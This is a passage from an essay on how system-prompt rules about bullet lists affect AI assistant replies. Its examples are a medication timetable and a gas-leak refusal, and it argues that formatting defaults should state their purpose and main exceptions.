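> * **Bedtime:** antibiotic, cholesterol tablet, painkiller

Some of the improvement comes from grouping the tablets by time, which a paragraph could do too. But the reader will check this information three times a day, perhaps in a hurry, and can stick the list on the fridge and tick off each dose. The information also contains no reasoning that bullets could damage.

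The Opus 4.7 prompt could produce either reply, depending on whether the model gave more weight to the ban on lists in explanations or to the exception for content that needs them. Fable 5.1's rules allow the list, since it clearly helps. But if the person adds, "I'm terrified I'll get it wrong," the rules conflict again, because Fable 5.1's also call for no formatting in personal and emotional chats.

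When an instruction to avoid lists includes its reason, a model can use that reason to judge when a list is still appropriate. A frightened person with five boxes of tablets is unlikely to mind a slightly formal timetable if it helps them avoid giving the wrong dose. The model can therefore write its reassurance in ordinary sentences and still include the list. A model given only the rule has no basis for making that exception.

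The ban on bullets in refusals, which Anthropic kept in Fable 5.1, has the same weakness. For example, someone who smells gas might ask how to repair their boiler. The assistant should decline to explain the repair, but it should also tell them to leave the switches alone, get everyone out and call the gas emergency number from outside. These steps are urgent and their order matters, so making them easy to see is much more important than softening the refusal.

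A firm default that states its purpose and main exception is a reasonable compromise. A developer could write, "Use plain sentences, because this is a conversation. Use a list when the person has steps to follow or will need to look something up again." This is nearly as predictable as a ban, and it works for the tablets and the gas leak. It still leaves some judgement to the model, such as whether a worried relative wants a timetable or comfort first.

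OpenAI's newer approach, which uses a user's feedback and context to guide style, could work better than any general default for people who use an assistant every day. They shouldn't have to keep asking for fewer bullets. The approach helps new users much less, because they have no history with the assistant and the model's default still determines the format of the first answer.
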